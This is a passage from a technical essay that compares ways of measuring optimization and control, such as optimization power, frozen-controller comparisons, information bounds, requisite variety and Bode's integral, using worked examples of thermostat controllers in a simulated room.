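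Earlier in the same discussion, Alex Altair, who has written several drafts on optimization, described the measure as an application of Bayesian reasoning. One starts from the belief that no optimization process is present and asks how surprising it would be for the outcome to rank this high. On this reading, the button that brings about the best world should score highly, because that outcome would be astonishing if nobody were aiming for it. The score does not measure how hard the button was to press.

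That answers the objection only if we accept that optimization power doesn't measure effort or ingenuity. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he distinguishes it from how impressive a solution looks to people. Deep Blue's programmers had to work out only once how to make a computer play chess well, but the program has to find good moves in every game. Likewise, an engineer works out a thermostat's rule once, and the device applies it for years. The steady temperature counts toward the device's score, but judging how clever the device is would require another measure.

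Although surprise depends on the observer, a thermostat's optimization power doesn't vanish for someone who knows everything about it. The surprise is relative to a baseline without the thermostat, and learning how the thermostat works doesn't change what the room would do without it. Better knowledge of the room could raise or lower the score, but doesn't tend to push it to zero.

### Utilities instead of rankings

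Because the measure uses only a ranking, it gives the same score whether the occupants mind errors in proportion to their size, their square or their fourth power. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest that the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. That requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

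The first obstacle is that utilities have no fixed scale. In the standard theory, they represent a person's choices between gambles, and multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant leaves those choices unchanged. A sound measure of optimization power shouldn't change either. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel examine John Wentworth's construction, which turns a utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average surprise of the outcomes under that distribution.

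The equivalence is exact, but the resulting bits are just units of utility, so they depend on the utility's scale. If utility is minus the squared error, the planner beats "off" by 5.26 − 1 = 4.26 bits in degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, every squared error is 3.24 times as large, so the planner's lead becomes 13.8 bits.

Their own attempt avoids this problem by measuring utility upward from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the default's expected utility, above that floor, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The units cancel, but the score depends on what the worst outcome is. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the best supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. If we add an outcome worth −100 that can never happen, the original three are worth 100, 103 and 104 above the new floor.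 The best then supplies 104/307 of the total, and the score rises to 1.56 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula for this sensitivity, though they describe the effect as lowering the score without limit, when it actually raises the score. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the real ones become nearly equal by comparison, and the score rises toward log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which is what the plain ranking gives. The formula still fails, because an unreachable outcome changes the score and removes the information about utilities that the formula was meant to add. It can't be applied to the test room at all, since errors there have no upper limit and so there is no worst outcome.

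A commenter on the post proposes replacing bits with a linear scale on which the default's expected utility is 0 and the highest possible utility is 1. If utility is minus the squared error, a controller's score is 1 − V/5.26, the fraction of the variance that it removes. "Off" scores 0, bang-bang 0.73, the planner 0.81 and the planner with a perfect forecast 1. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the scores. They depend on the utility function, as they should. With minus the absolute error instead, bang-bang scores 0.48 and the planner 0.56. This scale seems more convenient than bits for controllers with a known setpoint, but it requires a best possible outcome, which many goals lack.

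### Scoring the rule instead of the result

Yudkowsky also mentions scoring a plan by how improbably good its expected results are compared with all the plans someone might have chosen. This removes luck, because a rule's long-run variance doesn't depend on any one reading.

In the test room, the rival rules are all those of the form u = −kx that keep the temperature from running away. Under such a rule, a fraction φ = 0.9 − k of each error remains after one step, with φ between −1 and 1. If k is drawn evenly from the allowed range, the share of rules that do at least as well as a given one is |φ|, so its score is −log₂|φ|. "Off" has φ = 0.9 and scores 0.15 bits. The P controller has φ = 0.5 and scores 1 bit. The planner has φ = 0, which no other rule in the family matches, so its score is unlimited. The scores now depend on an arbitrary choice of rival rules instead of baseline temperatures,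 since including more badly tuned rules would raise them.

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, restated in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), replaces the hand-picked list with all possible policies and measures each one by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a given goal and environment, the calculation takes the length of the shortest program whose policy does at least as well as the one under study, then subtracts the length of the shortest description of that goal and environment. The score is the largest difference across all goals and environments. A policy scores highly if its goal is simple to state but only a complicated policy could achieve as much.

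No general procedure can compute these shortest lengths, but we can still estimate roughly how policies in the test room would score. The score can't exceed the length of the policy under study, because that policy is itself one of those that do at least as well. The planner's policy is u = −0.9x, so its score is at most the few symbols needed to write that down. Theoretical agents such as AIXI, an idealized learner that no computer could run, are at the top of the scale, with infinite scores.

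## Freezing the controller and comparing

The frozen-controller comparison comes from a 2022 series of posts by J Bostock, who wanted to avoid having to define a missing thermostat or a "null" action. The comparison holds the thermostat to the actions it would have taken without the disturbance. The frozen thermostat still heats and cools, but it doesn't respond to the disturbance, so any difference in the room's behavior when the thermostat is free to respond comes from its response.

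### The entropy version

The first version uses a heater with three settings (high, low and off) and a room with three temperatures (hot, warm and cold). In each step, the room's temperature rises one level if the heater is currently on high, stays the same if it is on low, and falls one level if it is off. At the same time, the room's current temperature determines the heater's next setting.

A "dumb" thermostat sets the heater to high in a cold room, low in a warm one and off in a hot one. A "smart" thermostat does the same, except that it switches to low when the room is cold and the heater is already on high, or when the room is hot and the heater is already off, because the correction is under way.

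| Heater and room now | Next, dumb thermostat | Next, smart thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| high, hot | off, hot | off, hot |
| high, warm | low, hot | low, hot |
| high, cold | high, warm | **low, warm** |
| low, hot | off, hot | off, hot |
| low, warm | low, warm | low, warm |
| low, cold | high, cold | high, cold |
| off, hot | off, warm | **low, warm** |
| off, warm | low, cold | low, cold |
| off, cold | high, cold | high, cold |

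Bostock's printed table for the dumb thermostat shows "off, hot" followed by "low, warm". The stated rules give "off, warm" instead, and Bostock's calculated probabilities agree with the rules.

The dumb thermostat always reacts one step late. If the room starts cold with the heater on high, it becomes warm while the heater is still on high, so it then becomes hot. It overshoots in the same way as it cools. The system cycles through six states forever unless it starts at "low, warm". The smart thermostat reaches "low, warm" within three steps from any start and stays there.

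To score them, Bostock starts with all nine combinations equally likely and runs the system for one step. The heater's setting and the room's temperature are now correlated, because the thermostat has reacted to the room. One copy keeps this correlation. In a second copy, the setting and temperature each keep their overall frequencies but are independent of each other. Both copies then run for one more step, and the score is the entropy of the second copy minus that of the first.

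Both copies of the dumb thermostat end with 2.73 bits of entropy, so it scores zero. No two of the states it can be in after the first step lead to the same next state, so the number of possible states doesn't shrink after that. The smart thermostat's intact copy ends at "low, warm" seven times out of nine and has 0.99 bits of entropy. Its scrambled copy has 2.09 bits, so the smart thermostat scores 1.1.

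Scrambling had already raised the smart system's entropy from 2.20 to 3.02 bits before the second step. Bostock subtracts this initial difference of 0.82 from the 1.1, which leaves 0.3 bits. The same subtraction would give the dumb thermostat −0.44 bits.

These scores depend heavily on the starting distribution. In an earlier post, Bostock began with the heater and room already matched (high with cold, low with warm, off with hot, each a third of the time). With that start, the dumb thermostat scored 1.1 bits and the smart one 2.2. A score of zero also seems too low for a device that turns the heat up when the room is cold. Household thermostats cycle too, and the width of the cycle is what matters to the occupants.

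Bostock then tried a thermostat with continuous temperatures but got stuck, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the coordinates and can be negative. Using variances instead of entropies gave an adjusted score that was always zero and an unadjusted one that fluctuated a lot.

The adjusted score is zero because this thermostat's rules are linear. One step stretches or shrinks every distribution by the same factor, whether or not it was scrambled first. The entropy gap between the two copies therefore doesn't change, and subtracting the initial gap leaves zero. The adjusted score would be zero for any linear controller of this kind, however well or badly it works.

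### The single-push version

Bostock's next version needs no probabilities. It compares three runs: one without a push, one with a small push to which the thermostat responds, and one with the same push but with the thermostat's actions copied from the first run. Subtracting the first run from each of the others gives the effect of the push with and without a response. The score used here is

log₂(effect with frozen actions / effect with a response),

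so one bit means that the response has halved what would otherwise remain. Bostock writes the ratio the other way up, which only changes the sign.

In Bostock's example, the room starts at 35 degrees with a target of 25, and the push is a thousandth of a degree. The heater's strength, k, is 0.01. The room doesn't leak heat, so the push never fades if the actions are frozen. When the thermostat responds, the score grows steadily and reaches about 14.6 bits after 1,000 steps. Doubling k to 0.02 raises it to about 29.7 bits.

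The doubling holds only for weak heaters. In this model the thermostat acts on a reading that is one step old, and the effect e of a push follows e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1). Solving this equation shows that the score grows fastest at k = 0.25, by 1 bit per step. At k = 0.5 the room overshoots and the average rate drops to half a bit per step, and at k = 1 the effect of the push never dies out.

Adding a large sinusoidal disturbance to the temperature did not change the score. The system is linear and the same disturbance is present in all three runs, so subtracting one run from another cancels it. For the same reason, the test room's random disturbances don't affect the scores of its linear controllers.

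### One push in the test room

Suppose the test room suddenly warms by one degree. If the controller's actions are frozen, only heat flow through the walls reduces the extra warmth, and each step leaves 90% of it. If the P controller responds, each step leaves 50%, so the score grows by log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits per step.

For PI, we also have to track the running total. It includes the present error, so it starts at 1, and the effect after one step is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4. The total is then 1.4, and the next effect is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.06. Continuing this way gives the following table.

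| Steps after the push | Effect, frozen | Effect, P | Effect, PI | Score, P (bits) | Score, PI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 1.70 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | −0.116 | 2.54 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | −0.192 | 3.39 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | −0.088 | 8.48 | 1.99 |

PI is ahead of P for the first three steps and behind at the fourth. Its 3.75 bits at the second step are mostly due to timing, because the room happens to be passing through the undisturbed temperature on its way to being too cold. The running total still includes the earlier warmth, so the controller keeps cooling. PI would rank well above P if only the second step were reported, but well below it if only the tenth were.

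The planner removes the push completely in one step, so its score is infinite from then on. "Off" scores zero at every step, because freezing its actions doesn't change them. This is an advantage over optimization power, where doing nothing scores 1.44 bits on average.

The bang-bang controller is awkward to score because its actions change only if the push moves the room across the setpoint. The run worked by hand earlier starts 2 degrees too warm. Adding another degree at the start doesn't change the heater's setting at any of the three steps, so the score is zero, the same as for "off". Adding 1.1 degrees leaves the room just above the setpoint at the second step instead of below it. The heater then cools instead of heating, and the third error is −0.65 instead of 0.55. The push therefore has an effect of 1.20 degrees, compared with 0.80 if the actions were frozen, so the score is −0.58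 bits.

Averaging over many runs doesn't settle the matter, because the score depends on how we average. A tiny push usually doesn't change the heater's setting, but occasionally it flips the setting and moves the next temperature by 2 degrees in the opposite direction. The chance of a flip is about 0.33 times the size of the push. If we let opposite effects cancel, the average effect after one step is 0.9 − 2 × 0.33, or about 0.24 times the push, and the controller scores 1.9 bits, more than P or PI. If we average the sizes of the effects instead, the average is 1.56 times the push, and the score is −0.8 bits.

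### From one push to the long run

For the linear controllers, one way to avoid choosing a moment is to square the effect at every step and add up the squares. For P, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33. This is also P's long-run variance, because the room receives an independent push at every step. With the controller frozen, the squared effects add up to 5.26, which is the variance for "off".

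We can convert the two variances into a difference in entropy. A bell curve with variance V has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeV) bits. The constant 2πe cancels when we subtract one entropy from another, so the reduction relative to "off" is ½ log₂(5.26/V) bits. This formula also gives the bang-bang controller a usable score, since its errors nearly follow a bell curve.

| Controller | Long-run variance | Entropy reduction relative to "off" (bits) |
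|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | about 1.44 | about 0.93 |
| PI | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| P | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| Planner | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The planner with a perfect forecast has no spread at all, so its reduction is infinite.

Entropy measures how narrow the spread of temperatures is, but not where it is centred. If someone leaves a heater on and the P controller settles 2 degrees too warm, its entropy reduction is still 0.99 bits. This is useful when nobody knows what a device is for, but it also means that a controller holding the room steadily at the wrong temperature scores as high as one holding it equally steadily at the right temperature.

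### How much a controller has to know

A responding controller has information about the push that a frozen one lacks. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2001) proves a limit on how much that information can help. The limit applies to a single step, in which the system starts in state X, the controller takes action C, and the system ends in state X′. A blind controller chooses C without using X, while a feedback controller can use a sensor to measure X.

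The controller's information about the state is the mutual information I(X;C), the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces one's uncertainty about the starting state. The bound is

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy any blind controller can remove + I(X;C).

Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The proof looks at one action at a time.

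1. Consider only the occasions when the feedback controller takes a particular action, such as full cooling. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always cools would do, except that the starting states are a selected group, mostly warm ones.
2. It therefore can't remove more entropy from that group than the best blind controller could remove from its most favourable starting distribution.
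3. Averaging over all the actions gives the same limit on the entropy removed when the action is known.
4. The sensor's sorting of the starting states into groups accounts for another I(X;C) bits. Mixing the groups together again at the end can only add entropy, so the total can't exceed the sum of the two terms.

The second step explains why the blind term has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. *Proof Explained*, a later walk-through of the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game in which the state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller's guess matches the string, the string becomes 00000. Otherwise, it becomes a random string other than 00000.

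Suppose there are two equally likely strings. A controller that can tell them apart needs one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, and the random strings that follow raise the entropy by about 2.5 bits. Using this entropy reduction of −2.5 bits as the blind term would make the bound false. The correct value is zero, which a blind controller achieves when there is only one possible string.

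### A one-bit sensor

Touchette and Lloyd analyze a controller whose sensor reports only which of several equal cells contains the state. The controller then subtracts the midpoint of that cell. With two cells, the sensor provides one bit.

Suppose a room's temperature error is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and +2 degrees, ignoring the walls and disturbances for now. The sensor reports only "too warm" or "too cold", and the controller lowers the temperature by 1 degree if it is too warm and raises it by 1 degree if it is too cold. Either way, the error ends up between −1 and +1, so its range halves and its entropy falls by one bit. A blind controller can only shift the whole range up or down, which removes no entropy, so this controller gains as much as one bit of sensing allows.

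It is also the bang-bang rule, and applying it again leaves the spread of errors unchanged. Errors between 0 and 1 move to between −1 and 0, and errors between −1 and 0 move to between 0 and 1. The sensor has provided another bit, and a half-degree adjustment would have used it to halve the spread again.

A controller can also waste information when its sensor is noisy. If the noise has the same variance as the error, the reading carries half a bit about the error. A controller that subtracts the whole reading replaces the error with the sensor's noise and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd show that scaling down the correction, in this case by half, recovers all of the half bit.

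The entropy a controller removes therefore gives only a minimum for the information it must have had, and this minimum may be far too low. *Proof Explained* gives an example from a version of the guessing game in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last has four bits of information. It lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. A blind controller can remove up to 1 bit, so the bound implies only that this controller has at least 1.17 bits of information. Starting it on strings that all end in 1 raises this minimum to 3 bits.

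### The bound in the test room

A blind controller can remove at most 0.15 bits of entropy from the test room in a step. Holding the heater at a fixed setting shifts the temperature but doesn't narrow its spread. The walls multiply the spread by 0.9, which removes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the disturbance then widens it again. Any controller that gets one bit from its sensor can therefore remove at most 1.15 bits in a step.

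When the planner takes over a room whose heater has been off, its first step cuts the variance from 5.26 to 1 and removes 1.20 bits, more than any controller with a one-bit sensor could remove in one step. The bang-bang controller removes only about 0.4 bits in its first step, because a heater with one unit of power is too weak for the large errors it starts with. Its long-run figure of 0.93 bits builds up over many readings, so the single-step limit doesn't apply to it. For controllers that run continuously, Touchette and Lloyd give a version of the bound that treats past actions as known and counts only new information.

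In the test room, the walls shrink errors even if nothing responds to them. Touchette and Lloyd also simulate a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which small errors grow. Near one of their four target points, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so a controller needs at least log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.59 bits of new information per step to stop the spread from widening. With a sensor that reports cells of a fixed width, this bound means the controlled states must cover a range at least 1.5 times as wide as a cell. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to that limit.

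The bound as stated doesn't cover the planner with a perfect forecast, because the planner's extra information is about the coming disturbance, not the current state. Having information also doesn't guarantee control. A thermostat with crossed wires has the same one bit of information as the bang-bang controller, but it heats a warm room and cools a cold one, driving the temperature away from the setpoint.

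## Testing which disturbances a controller rejects

A controller that quickly corrects for a single push, like the one in the frozen-controller comparison, may do badly against a push that lasts for hours or keeps changing direction. Robustness to disturbances is central to Flint's *The ground of optimization*, which defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set (the basin of attraction) into a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. Unlike optimization power, which measures how improbable the final result is, this definition depends on whether the system would still have reached the target states if someone had interfered along the way.

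### Balls, bottle caps and degrees of robustness

A ball in a valley meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone shoves it on the way down, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of perturbation than the ball alone. Flint sees a continuous gradient between these two cases, measured by how many kinds of perturbation the system can withstand and how large each can be.

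The robot also adds weak points. Cutting one wire may disable it, and reversing one sign in its code may make it carry the ball uphill. A heating controller has weak points too, such as the crossed wires mentioned earlier.

A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small set of places, so some definitions would count it as an optimizer. Flint excludes it because nothing brings back a molecule that gets out, so the target set, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin.

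One objection is that the definition doesn't fix the sizes of the two sets. For example, a bottle in a sealed room might have a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The same bottle counts as an optimizing system if the basin includes states with water elsewhere in the room, but not if it contains only states with all the water already inside.

The test room has the same problem. Under random disturbances the temperature never settles permanently, so we measure how often it is within the target range. If the range extends 1 degree either side of the setpoint, the temperature is within it 68% of the time with the planner and 34% of the time with no controller. If the range extends 5 degrees either side, the temperature is within it 97% of the time even with no controller, so the uncontrolled room would count as a good optimizing system.

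Flint also describes optimizing systems as physically closed, which creates a further difficulty. Daniel C, writing about thermodynamics and optimization, points out that under reversible physical laws, two different exact states of a closed system never evolve into the same later state. Only part of the system can converge, and the differences between its starting states end up elsewhere, such as in waste heat or the controller's memory. A claim that a heated room converges must therefore be about its temperature, not about every molecule in the building.

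### Finding what a system holds steady

For a controller, the definition suggests a simple procedure.

1. Choose the quantity to watch.
2. Apply a disturbance of known size, speed and kind (a single push, a constant one, a cycle or random noise).
3. Wait for the response to settle, and record the remaining error.
4. Repeat with the controller off.
5. Change the size, speed or kind, and start again.

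The linear controllers (P, PI and the planner) can be tested with only one size of push, because doubling the push doubles the error whether the controller is on or off. The bang-bang controller needs to be tested with several sizes, because its heater has only one strength.

The first step requires knowing which quantity the system controls. Perceptual control theory, a psychological theory that treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives, uses the test for the controlled variable to find out. The experimenter guesses a variable, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and works out how large the change would be if nothing resisted. If the actual change is much smaller, something is probably controlling that variable; otherwise, the experimenter tries another guess.

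In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken describes a person adjusting a target disk displayed with other disks. As long as the other disks stay the same, the person seems to be controlling the target's size. When they vary, it becomes clear that the person is controlling the relationship between the target and the other disks. Similarly, if the outdoor temperature stays at 10°C, a device that holds a room at 20°C looks the same as one that holds it 10 degrees warmer than outdoors.

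A constant push of 0.5 would warm the test room by 5 degrees if nothing responded. With the P controller on, the room warms by 1 degree, so something is cancelling 80% of the effect. The heater's setting moves from 0 to −0.4, so the controller isn't holding the setting steady. Because the test shows where the temperature settles, it could have corrected the observer in the optimization-power example who had the setpoint wrong by 2 degrees. But the result depends on the disturbance. Some pushes have a larger effect with the P controller on than with it off, and an experimenter who tried only those would conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature.

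### Three tests in the test room

The table gives the remaining error in degrees for two constant pushes and for a push that alternates between +1 and −1. For the alternating push, this error is the size of the swing on either side of the setpoint.

| Controller | Constant push of 0.5 | Constant push of 1.5 | Push alternating between +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Bang-bang | cycles between −0.5 and 1.5 | 5 | 1.05 |
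| P | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| PI | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Planner | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Planner with a perfect forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant-push figures come from setting x(t+1) equal to x(t), as for the P controller earlier. With the controller off, x = 0.9x + 0.5, so x = 5. The planner cancels what is left over from the previous step but not the new push, so the temperature is always 0.5 too high.

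The bang-bang controller never settles under the smaller constant push. While the room is too warm, the cooling outweighs the push by 0.5, which can take the temperature from just above the setpoint to almost 0.5 below it. The heater then switches to heating, which together with the push adds 1.5. The temperature ends up repeating a pattern every 11 steps, with an average error of 0.45 degrees.

A constant push of 1.5 is too strong for the bang-bang controller's heater. Full cooling removes only one unit of the push, and the room settles where x = 0.9x − 1 + 1.5, which is 5 degrees too warm. This error is due more to the heater's limit than to the control rule. To get the results in the table, P uses 1.2 units of cooling, the planner 1.35 and PI 1.5. If their heaters were also limited to one unit, all three would end up 5 degrees too warm as well. A breadth test that gave the bang-bang controller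 a weaker heater than the other controllers would therefore be partly a comparison of heaters.

The alternating push reverses the ranking of the controllers. If a fraction φ of each error remains after one step, a push of size 1 that changes sign every step makes the temperature swing by 1/(1 + φ). The swing is 1/1.9 = 0.53 with the controller off, 1/1.5 = 0.67 for P and 1 for the planner. For PI, the two-step equation gives 2/2.9 = 0.69. Compared with leaving the controller off, P increases the swing by 27%, PI by 31% and the planner by 90%, while the bang-bang controller doubles it.

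These controllers always correct one step late. After a warm push, the controller cools the room, but by then the next push is cold and the cooling adds to it. Stronger corrections make this worse. Only the planner with a perfect forecast does better than a heater left alone.

### Why the running total cancels a constant push

PI reaches zero error under a constant push because it keeps a running total of the error, which grows until it cancels the push and then stops changing. P and the planner keep no such total, so their cooling would stop if the error reached zero.

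The general result is the internal model principle. Informally, a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*). For a constant push, the next value equals the present one, and PI's running total follows the same rule whenever the error is zero.

In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the running total in PID control as the familiar example. In the stricter version they quote from Francis and Wonham, the controller must remove the error even when the properties of the controlled system vary. It can do this only if it uses feedback from the controlled quantity and contains a copy of the outside signal's dynamics. The planner with a perfect forecast therefore isn't a counterexample, because it gets zero error only when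 its model of the room is exactly right.

The internal model has to match the disturbance. PI's running total doesn't help against the alternating push, in which each value is minus the one before. A controller can instead store a value A, equal to the present error minus the previous value of A, so A flips sign at every step when the error is zero. With the rule u = −0.4x + 0.1A, the controller eventually cancels the alternating push completely, but the constant push of 0.5 then leaves an error of 1.11 degrees, slightly more than with plain P control.

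The planner can also acquire the missing model. Its model of the room treats disturbances as averaging zero, so it never learns that someone has left a heater on. Suppose it works out the last push by comparing the temperature with its prediction, and assumes that the next push will be the same. The error is then

x(t+1) = d(t) − d(t−1),

which is zero for a constant push. Against random pushes, however, the variance doubles from 1 to 2. Against the alternating push the room swings by 2 degrees, 3.8 times as much as with the heater left alone.

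In the test room, PI's running total settles at ten times the push, so anyone who reads the total can tell how strong the push is. This match is the sense in which the total is a "model", though the word may sound generous. *The internal model principle*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, goes through an abstract version of the theorem. The theorem assumes that the controller's next state depends only on its present one while it is keeping the system in its desired states, and that the controller's states over time are enough to identify the state of the whole system. It follows that each controller state matches one state of the whole system. A reader complained that this assumes its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but said that Wonham's claim is that working controllers naturally meet these assumptions.

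*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim. It proves that one can interpret any system that successfully regulates its environment as having a model of that environment, but not that one must. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that, for systems that run without outside input, an internal model in the control-engineering sense can always be interpreted as a kind of Bayesian belief updating. These results make it hard to identify a planner by whether it has a model. Under a constant push, PI has the relevant model and the planner, as defined here, does not.

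### Requisite variety

The bang-bang controller's cycle under a push of 0.5 has another cause, the lack of a −0.5 setting on its heater. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), covers such cases. If a regulator responds the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will generally differ, so it needs a different response for each disturbance to hold the outcome completely steady.

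Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of the regulator's actions. K is the variety that the system removes passively, known as buffering. If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, eight possible pushes have 3 bits and a heater with two settings has 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 2 bits of variety must remain, which means four different outcomes.

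People often quote a stronger version, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, this is false in general because it leaves out K. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement, but it copes with a complicated environment. The uncontrolled test room has no variety of action, but it still recovers from any single push because heat flows through its walls.

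Besides a variety of settings, a controller needs enough strength to cancel a disturbance and information about it before acting. Giving the bang-bang controller's heater a hundred settings between −1 and +1 would remove its cycle under a push of 0.5, but wouldn't help against a push of 1.5, because none of the new settings is strong enough. The planner has unlimited settings but still can't stop random pushes from reaching the temperature, because it acts before it knows what they are. It can only undo each push d one step later, with a heater setting of −0.9d.

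### Bode's integral

Making a linear controller better against slow disturbances makes it worse against fast ones, and a theorem determines the size of this trade-off. We can break any disturbance down into waves of different speeds, from a constant push to one that reverses at every step. For each wave, the controller multiplies the error that would occur with the controller off by a fixed factor. It rejects the wave if the factor is below 1 and amplifies it if the factor is above 1.

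| Time for one full cycle | P | PI | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60 steps (about a day) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 12 steps | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 steps | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 2 steps | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.90 |

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) proves that the logarithm of this factor averages exactly zero over all frequencies if the uncontrolled system is stable, as the test room is. A controller that rejects disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it in another.

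The proof is short for the P controller. A wave of frequency ω produces an error proportional to 1/|e^(iω) − 0.9| when the controller is off and 1/|e^(iω) − 0.5| when it is on. The factor is therefore

|e^(iω) − 0.9| / |e^(iω) − 0.5|.

The average of ln|e^(iω) − a| over all frequencies is zero whenever a is between −1 and 1, by a standard integral. The log magnitudes of the fraction's numerator and denominator therefore both average zero, and so does that of the whole fraction. This holds for any values in that range, not just 0.9 and 0.5, so retuning the controller doesn't change the average.

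The planner rejects the lowest 35% of frequencies, where its factor has a geometric mean of 0.44. It amplifies the other 65%, where the geometric mean is 1.56. The logarithms of these two means cancel when each is weighted by its share of the frequency range. P rejects only the lowest 25% of frequencies, and PI only the lowest 18%.

The trade-off is worse for an unstable system. If errors grow by a factor a > 1 at each step without control, the logarithm of the amplification factor has to average ln a instead of zero. Emami-Naeini and de Roover analyze a magnetic levitation system in which one kind of error grows by a factor of 1.22 per step. The average is 0.2, so the controller has to amplify disturbances more than it rejects them.

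Bode's theorem doesn't cover the bang-bang controller, which has no fixed factor for each frequency because its response depends on the size of the push. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) argues that the appropriate generalization for such systems uses information theory, and recovers Bode's formula from it in the linear case. Bode's theorem also doesn't cover the planner with a perfect forecast, since it assumes that the controller can respond only to disturbances that have already reached the output.

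### Choosing the weights

Bode's integral implies that if we averaged the logarithm of rejection equally over all frequencies, P, PI and the planner would all score zero, the same as a heater that never responds. To separate them, a breadth score has to give some disturbances more weight than others, and the ranking depends on the weights.

Saying that any of these controllers rejects "more disturbances" than the others would be misleading without stating how the disturbances are weighted, because the weights change the ranking. PI ranks first among the controllers without a forecast if only constant pushes count. The planner ranks first if the score is the share of frequencies rejected, or the variance under independent random pushes. Doing nothing ranks first if only the alternating push counts.

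Some weightings are still more reasonable than others. Suppose the disturbance mixes a constant push with an alternating one. Per unit of squared push, the constant part adds 100 to the squared error with the controller off but only 4 with P. The alternating part adds 0.28 with the controller off and 0.44 with P. P therefore does better than no control once the constant part exceeds about 0.2% of the total squared push.

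A test-room step corresponds to about 23 minutes, and weather and occupancy often persist for much longer, so a weighting for houses should probably favour slow disturbances. Control engineers already state such choices explicitly. In the design approach that Emami-Naeini and de Roover describe, the engineer sets a maximum for the factor over a range of low frequencies and requires only that it stay near 1 at high frequencies. Anyone reporting a breadth score could state its weights in the same form, along with the largest push tested.

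### Why the entropy rate doesn't fall

In the long run, the planner reduces the entropy of the temperature by 1.20 bits relative to "off". *Three laws of feedback systems* (Fang, 2014) proves that feedback can never push the entropy rate of the output below that of the disturbance. The two results are compatible because the planner's reduction is in entropy, not entropy rate.

The 1.20 bits refer to the spread of a single reading, without knowing any of the others. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next reading given all the earlier ones. In the test room, the earlier readings determine everything about the next temperature except the new push. The remaining uncertainty is therefore the entropy of that push, ½ log₂(2πe) = 2.05 bits, whichever controller is running.

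| Controller | Entropy of one reading (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.25 | 2.05 |
| P | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Planner | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Fang's proof doesn't require a linear controller, so the bang-bang controller also has an entropy rate of 2.05 bits. The limit doesn't apply to the planner with a perfect forecast, because its action depends on the upcoming push. For the linear controllers, the constant entropy rate is closely related to Bode's integral. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022) credits Zang and Iglesias (2003) and Martins and Dahleh (2008) with information-theoretic interpretations of the discrete-time integral. In *Bode integrals and laws of variety in linear control systems*, Zhang and Sun (2003) connect the integral with Ashby's ideas by using it to revise a conservation law of variety.

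A controller can remove only the predictable part of the variation. In the uncontrolled room, one warm reading usually follows another, so a person with the whole record could predict the next temperature as accurately there as in the planner's room. The planner uses that predictability to cancel the error in advance. Fang expresses this as an exact relation between variance and "whiteness", which is 1 for a signal whose readings are all uncorrelated. For the test room's linear controllers, variance multiplied by whiteness always equals 1, so a controller that does better against random pushes leaves a temperature record closer to pure noise. Whiteness is 0.19 in the uncontrolled room, 0.75 with P and 1 with the planner.

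## Inferring whether a controller is an agent or a device

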